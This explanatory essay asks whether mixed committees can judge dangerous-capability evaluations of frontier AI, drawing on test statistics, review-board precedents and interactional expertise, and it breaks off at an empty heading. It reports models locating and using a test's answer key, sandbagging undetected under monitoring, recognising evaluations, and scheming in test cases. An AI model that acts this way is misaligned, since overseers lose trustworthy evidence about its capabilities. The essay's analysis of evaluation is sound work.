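# Can mixed expert committees judge dangerous capability findings in frontier AI models?

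## The findings, the committees and the question

AI companies test their strongest models for abilities that could help someone cause mass harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks. Specialists run the tests, and then mostly executives and directors decide what to do about the results. Some of these decision-makers sit on what is in effect a mixed committee, which combines specialists in the subject with members from other fields or the public. It is unclear whether such a committee can judge the findings itself or can only trust whoever presents them.

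OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced one such finding on August 7, 2026. It said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Staff had run the evaluations over the previous few days and reached the conclusion the night before. Critical is the top level in the company's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In cybersecurity, a model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches this level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given little more than the goal.

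OpenAI has a board committee that can delay a release, and when OpenAI announced that it would become an independent body, its members included a retired US Army general and a former general counsel of Sony. The company's August posts about Astra do not mention the committee, but the general or the lawyer might be told in a briefing that the company cannot rule out that Astra has crossed the line, and then have to decide whether the release should wait. That finding means only that the tests so far have failed to exclude the capabilities. The model might be very dangerous, or a few days of testing might have settled little. Waiting is also expensive. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), eleven days later, the company reported "great cost and delays" to its research from tighter security, with its largest planned training run of one kind still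 on hold.

OpenAI continued testing, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by September 1 the company had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI released the model two days later, at first limiting the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The company's later account therefore supports the caution of August 7, but it doesn't show whether a director with no background in the field could have recognized that day that caution was right.

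### What the tests measure

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The term has no fixed technical cut-off. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by what models can do, without a set size or amount of training computation, and notes that the boundary moves with the tools and permissions people give a model. A committee's approval can therefore become outdated. OpenAI's framework accordingly calls for a new assessment when the company changes how it deploys an existing model, for example by letting customers train it further.

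A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help people do, something that could cause severe harm. OpenAI defines "severe" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It uses two kinds of test. Scalable evaluations are automated, and each has a preset score that serves as a warning sign. Deep dives are slower and may involve experts attacking the model, laboratory studies or outside evaluators. Testers infer whether a model could help make a weapon without building one themselves. In biology, they ask it about the stages of making one, from the first idea to release, including how to fix laboratory procedures that go wrong.

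The results matter because companies' safety policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which stronger safeguards become mandatory. At OpenAI, a model that reaches the High level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development as well. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has an equivalent policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). One of its thresholds concerns AI that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential. A committee is needed because a test score alone can't determine how much help is significant. OpenAI accordingly describes the decision that a model has crossed a threshold as partly a "holistic judgment".

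Thresholds like these depend on uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it. A claim about uplift means little unless the reader knows what the model is being compared with. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools available in 2021. For its threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline.

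Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training and repeated attempts that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. OpenAI's testers run the model at its highest settings, in a version that rarely refuses requests, with the best supporting software they have, but the company still treats their findings as a lower bound because somebody may later find a better method. A model that fails a test for a dangerous capability may therefore still have it, in which case the result is a false negative. This possibility explains why evaluators so often fall back on the wording presented to the imagined general.

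### How a finding reaches a committee

Under OpenAI's April 2025 procedure, testers run the automated evaluations on each model in scope and compile a Capabilities Report, noting anything that should affect how people read the scores. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders whom OpenAI's top management appoints for one-year terms. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a deep dive. It makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. Management may also decide without the group. The board's committee can call for reports, and the board can reverse the decision where necessary. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, so some of these details may change.

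Anthropic's process is similar. Its own experts draft a Risk Report, colleagues and usually some trusted outsiders criticise it, and the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy approve it and decide. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors, receive the report only after that. The company needs their explicit approval only where its case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose risks anyway. The board and the trust also receive the internal criticism. This may matter more than it seems to, because a director who cannot find the weak point in an analysis may still be able to follow an argument about it between experts.

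At both companies, then, the least specialised readers see the finding last, after other people have chosen what goes into it. This is usually called information asymmetry, where the people reporting to a committee know relevant things that the committee does not. It can arise even when nobody hides anything, because testers watch a model succeed and fail over many attempts, while a briefing has room only for the conclusion and perhaps a few examples.

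### Two older kinds of committee

Other institutions have used committees of laypeople and specialists to judge hazards for about half a century. In the US, an institutional review board (IRB) reviews research on human subjects before it may begin. Congress made such boards a condition of federal funding for this research in the National Research Act of 1974, two years after the press revealed that government doctors had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades in a study at Tuskegee, Alabama. Federal regulations now set the membership rules. *IRB membership* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires at least five members of varying backgrounds. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) requires that they include at least one member whose main concerns are scientific, one whose main concerns are nonscientific, and one non-affiliated member, who has no other tie to the institution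 whose work the board reviews. Members with a conflicting interest do not take part in the review. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) uses nearly the same wording for research under the Food and Drug Administration.

The University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences tells its researchers, in *Who, exactly, needs to be in attendance*, that a board meeting can go ahead without the chair but not without a non-scientist. The US has about 2,300 of these boards, most of them at universities, according to GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the audit office of the US Congress.

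An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) reviews research with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different sources. Many IBCs also review work with other biological hazards. Granted's *NIH Wants to Retire the Rulebook Biology Has Used Since 1976* (2026) traces these committees to 1976, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, published guidelines on recombinant DNA research. Biologists had met at Asilomar in California the year before to discuss the dangers of such work, because nobody knew what would happen if an engineered organism escaped. IBCs have a weaker legal basis than IRBs, since the NIH Guidelines are a condition of funding and not a regulation. The Guidelines call for at least five members with the combined expertise to assess the research, including at least two from outside the institution who represent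 the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment. Committees have had to publish their minutes since June 2025, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a draft policy that will replace the Guidelines once it is final.

These are the obvious precedents for an AI committee. Each works inside or for an institution that would like the project to go ahead, and each has to protect people who take no part in its discussions. But they differ from an AI committee in several ways, and timing is probably the most important. IRBs and IBCs mostly review a researcher's plans, so they can ask for changes before anyone is at risk. An AI committee reviews results, when the model already exists, employees may be using it, and the company has spent heavily on it. Holding up a plan sets a researcher back some weeks or months, but holding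 up a finished model delays a product while rivals carry on. Anthropic argues in its policy that if careful developers paused alone, those "with the weakest protections would set the pace", an argument IRBs rarely hear from medical researchers.

Lay members of an IRB are also competent to judge part of what they review. The board must check that participants get enough information to consent, and an ordinary person is a fairly good judge of whether another would understand the form. A report on how well a model writes attacks on a web browser has no part that a layperson can judge in this way. IRB approval is also a legal condition of starting the research it covers, whereas a company's committee has largely the powers that the company has agreed to give it. Anthropic calls its own policy voluntary, and in the Astra case, a White House official told Axios, in *OpenAI slows release of Astra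 model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay.

### Four tasks

To "meaningfully evaluate" a finding involves at least four jobs, and there is no reason to expect a mixed committee to be equally capable of all of them. Anthropic's policy already separates these jobs to some extent, with different provisions for procedural compliance, the adequacy of the information, the rigour of the analysis and the balance of risk and benefit.

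The most familiar of these jobs is checking that the company followed its process, such as whether the model went through every test the policy requires and whether the advisory group saw the report before the chief executive decided. A lawyer may well be better at this than a machine-learning researcher. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a review is limited because a company can follow every step and still be wrong about its model.

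Judging whether the evidence supports the claim is harder. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known vulnerabilities. OpenAI's testers were concerned about contamination, meaning that the model might have seen the answers in training, so they built a new test from 20 vulnerabilities that had become known more recently. This concern is easy to explain, but it would not occur to most generals. To a committee member who had never heard of contamination, a perfect score would sound conclusive, and they would have had no reason to ask for the second test.

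Noticing what is missing from a report is a separate skill, because the report won't mention an experiment that nobody ran. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of Astra's release, disclosed that the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. Someone who does not know that models can do this will not ask whether anyone checked. But outsiders sometimes ask questions that specialists have stopped asking, which is one of the better arguments for including them. Some errors are unlikely to come to light in a briefing, whichever committee member asks the questions. For example, according to the change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the public account of the model's testing, the company corrected a set of health-related scores nineteen days after release because the original runs were misconfigured.

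Deciding how much risk is acceptable is a different kind of task. OpenAI's standard for release is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and no experiment can establish what is sufficient. Evaluation specialists have no special authority on that question, and those who work for the company have a stake in the answer, so the case for a mixed committee is strongest here. But the decision still depends on the evidence, because a member who would accept a one-in-a-million chance of disaster but not a one-in-a-thousand chance needs someone to tell her which one she is looking at.

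She could take that part on trust. Deference means accepting a claim because of who makes it, without judging the evidence oneself, and nobody on a board can avoid it entirely. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) want decision-makers to write down what they understand directly, what they defer on and why that trust is warranted, and whether the decision depends on anything they do not understand. They also devised ways to test this understanding, such as giving decision-makers a plausible but logically flawed machine-written analysis to see whether they catch the flaw. They worked through the method on a fictional robotics company and on the argument of a book about AI catastrophe, but nobody had taken the tests when the paper was published.

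Almost no studies have directly examined mixed expert committees, with real members, real findings and some measure of whether the members judged well. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades the written policies of twelve companies on points such as whether they designate people to challenge management about risk, but the grades don't measure how well committees judge findings. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsettled how far anyone, including specialists, can rely on capability assessments for decisions about risk. A proper study would also need to know the right answer, which is often unavailable. If a company releases a model and no catastrophe follows, its committee may have judged well or may have been lucky. GAO found no validated measures of effectiveness even for IRBs, which have a long history. The remaining evidence is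 indirect and comes from experiments on how people and groups handle claims they cannot check, and from the records of committees that have done comparable work for decades.

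## What an evaluation result tells a reader and what it leaves out

Outsiders rarely see exactly what a company's committee reads. The nearest public substitutes are the long accounts that companies publish of their tests, usually called system cards or model reports, and those that some government bodies and contractors publish of their own. The companies' public accounts are probably less detailed than the internal versions, because a company has good reason to withhold details that would help an attacker. They still give a fair idea of what a director would have to read, and of how much of it needs training she may not have.

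### Threat model and task

Testers start from a threat model, an account of who might cause the harm, by what route, and what stops them now. They then pick tasks that stand in for the hard parts of that route. For example, questions about failed laboratory procedures might stand in for the trouble a novice would have growing a virus. If the novice's main obstacle is instead poor manual skill or a supplier who questions the order, a model can score well on the test without making anyone more dangerous. The test can also underestimate the danger if it leaves out a stage where the model would help a great deal.

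A director with no scientific training has a fair chance of spotting this kind of mismatch, and a retired general may know more than the testers about who attacks whom, but both need to know what the tasks were. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting such tests. It gives the example of a published multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols, which OpenAI rewrote as open-ended questions for its o3 model. OpenAI wanted a harder and more realistic test and probably got one, but readers who knew the original could no longer compare the scores unless the company explained exactly what it had changed.

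Scores are harder to interpret than tasks. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench. On another hacking test, FrontierCyber, it solved 86 of 226 challenges, or 38 percent, according to *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by Irregular, a company that tests models' offensive security skills. Irregular still found a large advance, because OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had solved only 34. A perfect score mostly means that the test had no questions that were too hard for the model, and a score of 38 percent means very little to someone who doesn't know what the challenges were.

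Averages also leave out information. TechInformed reported that in one simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, reached step 17 on average, while the leading US models reached step 28.5. The later steps need longer chains of action and more specialist knowledge, so the gap between the models is probably wider than a reader could tell from the two averages alone.

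### Elicitation, and models that recognise a test

A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers prompted it badly or stopped too early, or that its safeguards made it refuse. McCaslin and colleagues note that readers of published reports often can't tell which. They also point to reports with results only for models whose safeguards were on, which makes a model look less dangerous than it will be once someone gets around the safeguards. A committee member can look for a statement about safeguards and ask for one if it's missing. She is much less likely to be able to judge the quality of the prompting, and a specialist might have to try the model herself to judge it.

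All of this assumes that a model treats a test like any other task. In March 2026 Anthropic reported on a run of Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of web research. The model inferred that the questions probably came from a test, identified which one, found the answer key and used it. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects this and other cases. Anthropic's researchers also examined models' internal activity and found signs of test recognition in about 26 percent of the problems in a standard coding test and 16 percent of those in a test of destructive coding, but in under 1 percent of real conversations. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it might be in a test in roughly 9 percent of the transcripts from one alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. These figures come from different tests and can't be compared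 directly, but they suggest that someone who reads only what a model writes will miss many cases of test recognition.

It is less clear how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research found that models acted covertly more often when researchers suppressed their reasoning about being tested, and less often when researchers inserted such reasoning. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing such reasoning had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. The effect may well depend on the model and the behaviour being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that at least one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model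 appeared to recognise the evaluation.

How much a committee should worry depends on what the company is claiming. If a model breaks into a network during a test, it can break into that network, whether or not it treated the situation as a test. A claim that the model rarely does something is much less reliable. Vishwarupe and colleagues give an invented example in which a model schemes in 5 percent of test cases and the company's limit is 10 percent. If the test setting suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25 percent, so the model passes despite exceeding the limit. More runs of the same test would not correct the error, because they would share the same bias.

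The equivalent for dangerous capabilities is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, which Astra could hide when OpenAI's testers pushed it to. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained five models. Some would underperform under certain conditions, and the others were decoys that kept their abilities but might confuse an investigator. A second team, which didn't know which was which, could not reliably tell them apart. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct demonstration of the task restored its full performance, but the same training sometimes raised a decoy's score too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. A director would see none of this in a table of results, so she can only ask whether anyone looked for sandbagging and how.

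### The number of runs

Models respond differently to the same prompt on different occasions, so testers run a task several times. Suppose a model fails in all ten of its runs. If it has a probability *p* of succeeding on any one run, and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one at which this chance drops to 5 percent:

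*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a model fails all ten runs, the one-sided 95 percent upper bound on its success rate is 26 percent, so it might still succeed about one time in four. Thirty failures in thirty runs lower the bound to 9.5 percent, which is still not negligible.

Low success rates matter because an attacker can try again. A model with a 2 percent chance of success per attempt will fail all ten runs of a test about 82 percent of the time, so its testers will probably report no success. Over 100 attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87 percent. To exclude a 2 percent rate with 95 percent confidence, the testers would need 149 runs without a success. These figures assume independent attempts, but real attempts aren't fully independent, since a model may fail every time for the same reason. In biology, each attempt also uses materials and perhaps weeks of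 work, so 100 attempts are more realistic for hacking than for growing a virus.

The same caution applies when a company compares two models. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. A newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and the earlier version did so in 3 of 10. If the two versions were equally capable, with a success rate near one half, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about a quarter of the time. Journalists don't always account for the margin of error. ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026) based its headline on average pass rates of 71.4 and 68.6 percent, a difference that AISI described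 as within that margin.

A lawyer could check most of this with a calculator. She would need the number of runs and the number of successes, and she would need to be told that zero successes in ten runs is only weak evidence that a model lacks a capability.

### The human comparison

Testers often compare a model's performance with a person's, but the figure for the person may only be an estimate. TechInformed reported, for example, that evaluators estimated a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the network attack used to test Kimi K3. Such an estimate may be accurate, but it is weaker evidence than measured times from real experts.

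Researchers can measure uplift directly in a controlled trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports one run in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either AI models or the internet only, on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic material. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) completed the workflow, against five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded against 55 percent. None of these differences was statistically significant.

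The trial doesn't establish that AI models give novices no help with dangerous biology, though a busy reader would conclude that it does. So few people finished that even if ten people had finished in the group with models, twice as many as in the other group, the difference would not have been statistically significant. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, their best estimate was that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models may have hindered people slightly or may have more than doubled their chances. The trial also tested only novices, using models from mid-2025 that are far behind those a committee would be considering now.

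The trial is still much better evidence than a question set, because people had to handle the cells. A layperson can easily follow the design, and probably the raw counts too. She is likely to misread "no significant difference" as "no difference", as many people with scientific degrees do. Companies rarely base a verdict on one trial. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran two uplift trials, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic biology scenario. It also had experts try to get dangerous help from the model and ran automated tests.

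### Threshold and verdict

Somebody then has to compare all this with the company's threshold, whose wording may give little guidance. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, all twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining the risk they would tolerate. Their thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. A director can see this vagueness for herself, and may notice it sooner than the testers, who have worked with the wording for years and know what they mean by it.

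The verdict can be just as hard to interpret. Anthropic judged in 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged that the model could not replace the experts whose scarcity holds back novel weapons, and it held both judgments "with some uncertainty". A reader can't tell from that phrase whether the company saw a 5 percent chance of being wrong or a 40 percent chance. A committee member can ask for a number without knowing any virology, although the answer will be somebody's opinion rather than a calculation.

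Readers can judge a finding that a model has a dangerous capability more easily than a finding that it lacks one. By September 2026 OpenAI could report that in expert-led tests Astra had built an attack that took effect when a browser opened a file, escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. Astra had also combined flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. A general can understand why those results are alarming, and she needs to trust the testers only about whether they happened and whether the targets were as well protected as they sounded. To accept that a model lacks such abilities, she would have to trust the testers' account of everything they tried and trust that they hadn't overlooked a method that would have worked.

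### The Zero Energy result

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, AISI's report of December 1, 2026 on two OpenAI models, is a good case to read closely because it discloses most of what a careful reader would want to know. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to attack without human help. It imitates the systems of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. Earlier AISI ranges contained a weak route that the designers had planted for models to find. The report describes Zero Energy as having stronger controls and no planted route.

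GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its attempts. The older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its attempts, not counting a twelfth that an unrelated fault cut off. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in that title is the time for the single best run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) warns against comparing those five hours with the five months AISI spent on the range, as some coverage did, because that compares the time to pass a test with the time to build one.

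Twelve successes in twelve runs imply a true success rate of at least 78 percent on this range, by the same arithmetic as before. AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's view that both models meet its Critical threshold, particularly the part about devising and carrying out a new attack on a hardened target from a high-level goal. Three conditions of the test affect how much a committee could rely on that conclusion.

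AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards off. This is the right choice for deciding about the threshold, because the threshold concerns what a model can do, and someone who stole the model would not leave the safeguards on. But a director who missed the sentence about safeguards might think that any subscriber could do what the model did in the test. To decide about release, the committee would also need to know how well the safeguards hold, which this test did not measure. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests meant to trick it into forbidden cyber assistance, which leaves about one in twelve for the company's other defences to catch.

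The network also had automated security controls but no staff watching it. According to Thesis9, the test therefore provides no evidence on whether a model could escape notice, keep its access or do real damage on a live network. A median run of more than 15 hours would give a security team a long time to notice something odd, but we don't know whether they would have. The general is best placed to appreciate why the lack of staff matters, since she has presumably spent some of her career considering what guards add to a physical barrier.

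The last condition arose from a setup error, which gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after first getting in. The result is therefore good evidence that the models can move through a network and take it over, but much weaker evidence that they can break in from outside. Of the three conditions, this one bears most directly on the verdict, because OpenAI's threshold refers to "end-to-end" attacks, and one could argue that an attack that starts inside the network is not end-to-end. AISI evidently didn't think the error invalidated its conclusion, and OpenAI had other evidence for its rating. But a committee member would raise the objection only if she saw the sentence about the error alongside the exact wording of the threshold, and the two are in documents from different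 organisations. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

The test may have been harder than real life in some ways. The models had no internet access. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to navigate. AISI regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". It also cautions that GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, might have succeeded with more time, more computation or different prompting, so even its complete failure on this range doesn't rule out that it has the capability.

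A non-specialist could follow almost all of this reasoning once someone had explained it, but she could not have found the setup error herself. If AISI had missed or omitted the error, the report would have looked more convincing, and a reader would have had no reason to be suspicious.

### Better reports, clearer arguments and more access

STREAM, a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, is one of several proposals to make evaluation results easier for outsiders to judge. It was developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups, from the relevance of the threat to the interpretation of the results. A developer who follows the standard reports the number of runs, the safeguards active during testing and the results that would rule a capability in or out. The developer also reports how long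 staff had to interpret the results before release and whether they disagreed notably about what the results meant. A director could make good use of the last two items without knowing any biology, since a rushed or disputed interpretation deserves more questions in any field.

The first version of STREAM covers question-and-answer benchmarks in chemistry and biology, and gives only preliminary guidance on uplift trials. It also addresses only the quality of reporting, so a company could report a poor test perfectly. When details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues want the company to show those details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and print that body's statement in the report.

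Audits suggest that such a checklist would catch many omissions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM standard. All three predate the standard, and each included useful details that the others lacked. But all were weak on examples of test questions and on the details of elicitation. Readers need the examples to judge whether the tasks resemble the threat, and the elicitation details to interpret a low score. Earlier reviews that McCaslin and colleagues cite found reports with no human comparison at all, and others that placed a model "above human average" without specifying which humans. These gaps may all be unintentional, and staff who withhold information on purpose are a separate problem.

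A safety case goes further. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system poses acceptable risk. The argument may be that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it has the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. A company arguing that its model can't help anyone make a virus would have to state that the model scored badly on certain tasks, that those tasks cover the difficult stages, that the testers elicited the model's full ability, and that the model wasn't deliberately underperforming. A layperson can see that the conclusion fails if any of these claims is false, and she can ask which of them the company is least sure about, but she can't check them herself. A tidy structure may also make a weak argument more persuasive, which is presumably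 why Barrett and colleagues proposed testing decision-makers on plausible but flawed analyses.

Outsiders can also test the model themselves instead of reviewing the company's written risk report. The value of an outside test depends heavily on what the company lets the testers do. Apollo Research and AISI, for example, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels of access. They match these levels to the phrases that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses for "appropriate" access.

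| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the company tells them | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read the outputs | Minimal information | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Also see some internals, such as the probabilities behind each word | Substantial information | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Examine all the internals and train the model further | Comprehensive information | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

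Deeper access should reduce false negatives, because evaluators can try more ways of bringing out an ability, and false alarms, because they can rerun doubtful tests. Charnock and colleagues drew the levels from existing literature, expert discussions and the wording of the code, so how many errors each level would prevent remains unknown. Companies also have reasons to withhold deeper access, since an evaluator could leak trade secrets or misuse a model that no longer refuses requests. The labels would still be useful to a committee. A director who reads that an independent evaluator found no dangerous capability could ask what level of access the evaluator had and for how many days, and would know that four days at AL1 offers little reassurance.

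## Interactional expertise: understanding a field without practising it

A director who will never run an evaluation might still learn to discuss evaluations with the people who do. Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, argue that someone who has such conversations for long enough can make sound technical judgments about a field without being able to do its work. If they are right, a mixed committee doesn't have to take everything on trust. But learning this way takes far more time than most directors have.

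The idea came from Collins's experience of studying physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space and time. Crease (2007), in *Experts*, reports that Collins noticed over lunch he was talking physics with them quite fluently, although he had not studied the subject since school. He could not have done their calculations or built their equipment. Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, called his kind of fluency interactional expertise, and the ability to do a field's work contributory expertise.

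Collins and Evans wanted to work out who should take part in technical decisions that affect the public. Other sociologists had shown that people without scientific qualifications sometimes know things that scientists need. That is a good reason to consult more people, but it does not show where to stop. Collins and Evans would admit people to the technical part of a decision for their relevant experience, with or without a certificate. Under this rule, a farmer may count as an expert even when a distinguished scientist from another field does not.

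### Tacit knowledge and the ladder of expertise

In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), Collins and Evans base their theory on tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot explain. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), Collins gives the example of Russian measurements of how slowly a vibrating sapphire crystal loses energy. Other scientists needed years to repeat them, and Collins emphasises how much personal contact between laboratories mattered.

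Collins later distinguished three kinds of tacit knowledge, which *Bringing tacit knowledge back to contributory and interactional expertise* (Reyes-Galindo and Duarte, 2015) summarises. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could write down but haven't. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a social group, and a person gets it only by spending time in the group.

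Machine learning has all three, according to *What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026), which examines why researchers struggle to reproduce published results. Researchers can recover some of the decisions that papers leave out by reading the code of related papers. They discover others by running the code and watching what happens, and others, such as the usual ways of preparing data, by comparing what many groups do. Dangerous capability evaluations probably have similar gaps. An experienced tester may be able to tell from a log that a run failed because of broken software rather than a weak model, but may struggle to explain how.

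*The benefits of acquiring interactional expertise* (Plaisance, 2020) describes the five levels into which Collins and Evans divide knowledge of a field. The lowest is beer-mat knowledge, which consists of isolated facts like those printed on beer mats. A director at this level knows what sandbagging means. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of reading notes on their book, compares this to knowing how a bishop moves, which doesn't make someone a chess player.

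Popular understanding comes from good journalism and popular books. It gives a fuller picture but leaves out most of the caveats, so it is suitable only for settled science. At this level, our director would know why developers worry about sandbagging. Primary source knowledge comes from research papers. With it, she would also know how researchers have tried to detect sandbagging and where their methods fail.

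She could get that far by reading alone. Interactional expertise would let her discuss an odd score with the testers and know which published detection methods they take seriously and which they have quietly dropped. To design the check and run it, she would need contributory expertise. Contributory experts normally have interactional expertise too, because they had to learn the field's language to learn its work.

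### Why reading is not enough

In 1996 Joseph Weber, a physicist who had claimed early detections of gravitational waves, published a paper that linked them to bursts of gamma rays. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, report that other gravitational-wave physicists ignored it. Physicists knew this from talking to one another, but an outsider who found the paper in a library would have had no way of knowing, because it had been properly published.

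Such mistakes can do great harm. Scientists had reached a consensus on anti-retroviral drugs, but Thabo Mbeki, then president of South Africa, came across disputes about them on the internet and claimed that there was no consensus. His government withheld the drugs from pregnant women with HIV. A conscientious director who reads up on evaluations could make a milder version of this error. She would find conflicting papers on how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test, and she would not know which results the testers believe.

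Outsiders also tend to be too confident. Collins and Evans call this "distance lends enchantment". They observed that the scientists closest to a dispute stay uncertain longest, while colleagues in neighbouring fields, who hear only condensed accounts, make up their minds sooner. People who have to act on the science have another reason to ignore small doubts, because they usually have to choose between doing something and not doing it. Both reasons apply to a board, which reads a summary and then decides whether to release a model, so directors will probably be surer of a finding than the testers who produced it. A company could easily check this by asking both groups, before the decision, for the probability that the finding is correct.

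An argument in 2000 between Collins and Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO gravitational-wave project, shows more clearly what interactional expertise involves. LIGO was building detectors four kilometres long, and critics wanted more research on a 40-metre prototype first. Barish replied that the prototype had already reduced noise to the necessary level, and that the hundredfold increase in length would provide the remaining sensitivity.

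Collins asked whether the prototype had been using power recycling, a way of getting more light into the instrument. It had not, and the large detectors would need it, so he asked whether the new configuration might produce noise that nobody had yet seen. "Of course," said Barish, but he regarded this as an engineering problem, not a fundamental obstacle. The equivalent question for a director is whether the testers gave the model the same tools and settings that customers will have. That question is easy to ask once somebody has suggested it, but Collins thought of his own during the conversation. He warned his readers that a clear explanation can make people feel they understand a field when they don't, so better-written reports may not solve the problem.

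Collins did not think he should have made the decision. Barish had to take responsibility for the project, and Collins accepted that decisions in such a specialised science should stay with the scientists.

The evidence for the theory is rather thin because much of it comes from one sociologist's experience of one field. Collins later passed a blind test in which physicists compared his written answers with a real physicist's, but the test excluded mathematical questions. He and Evans also proposed a stronger claim, that a person who has only talked to practitioners can become as fluent as they are. They call it a bold conjecture that may be wrong.

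### Managers, reviewers and committees

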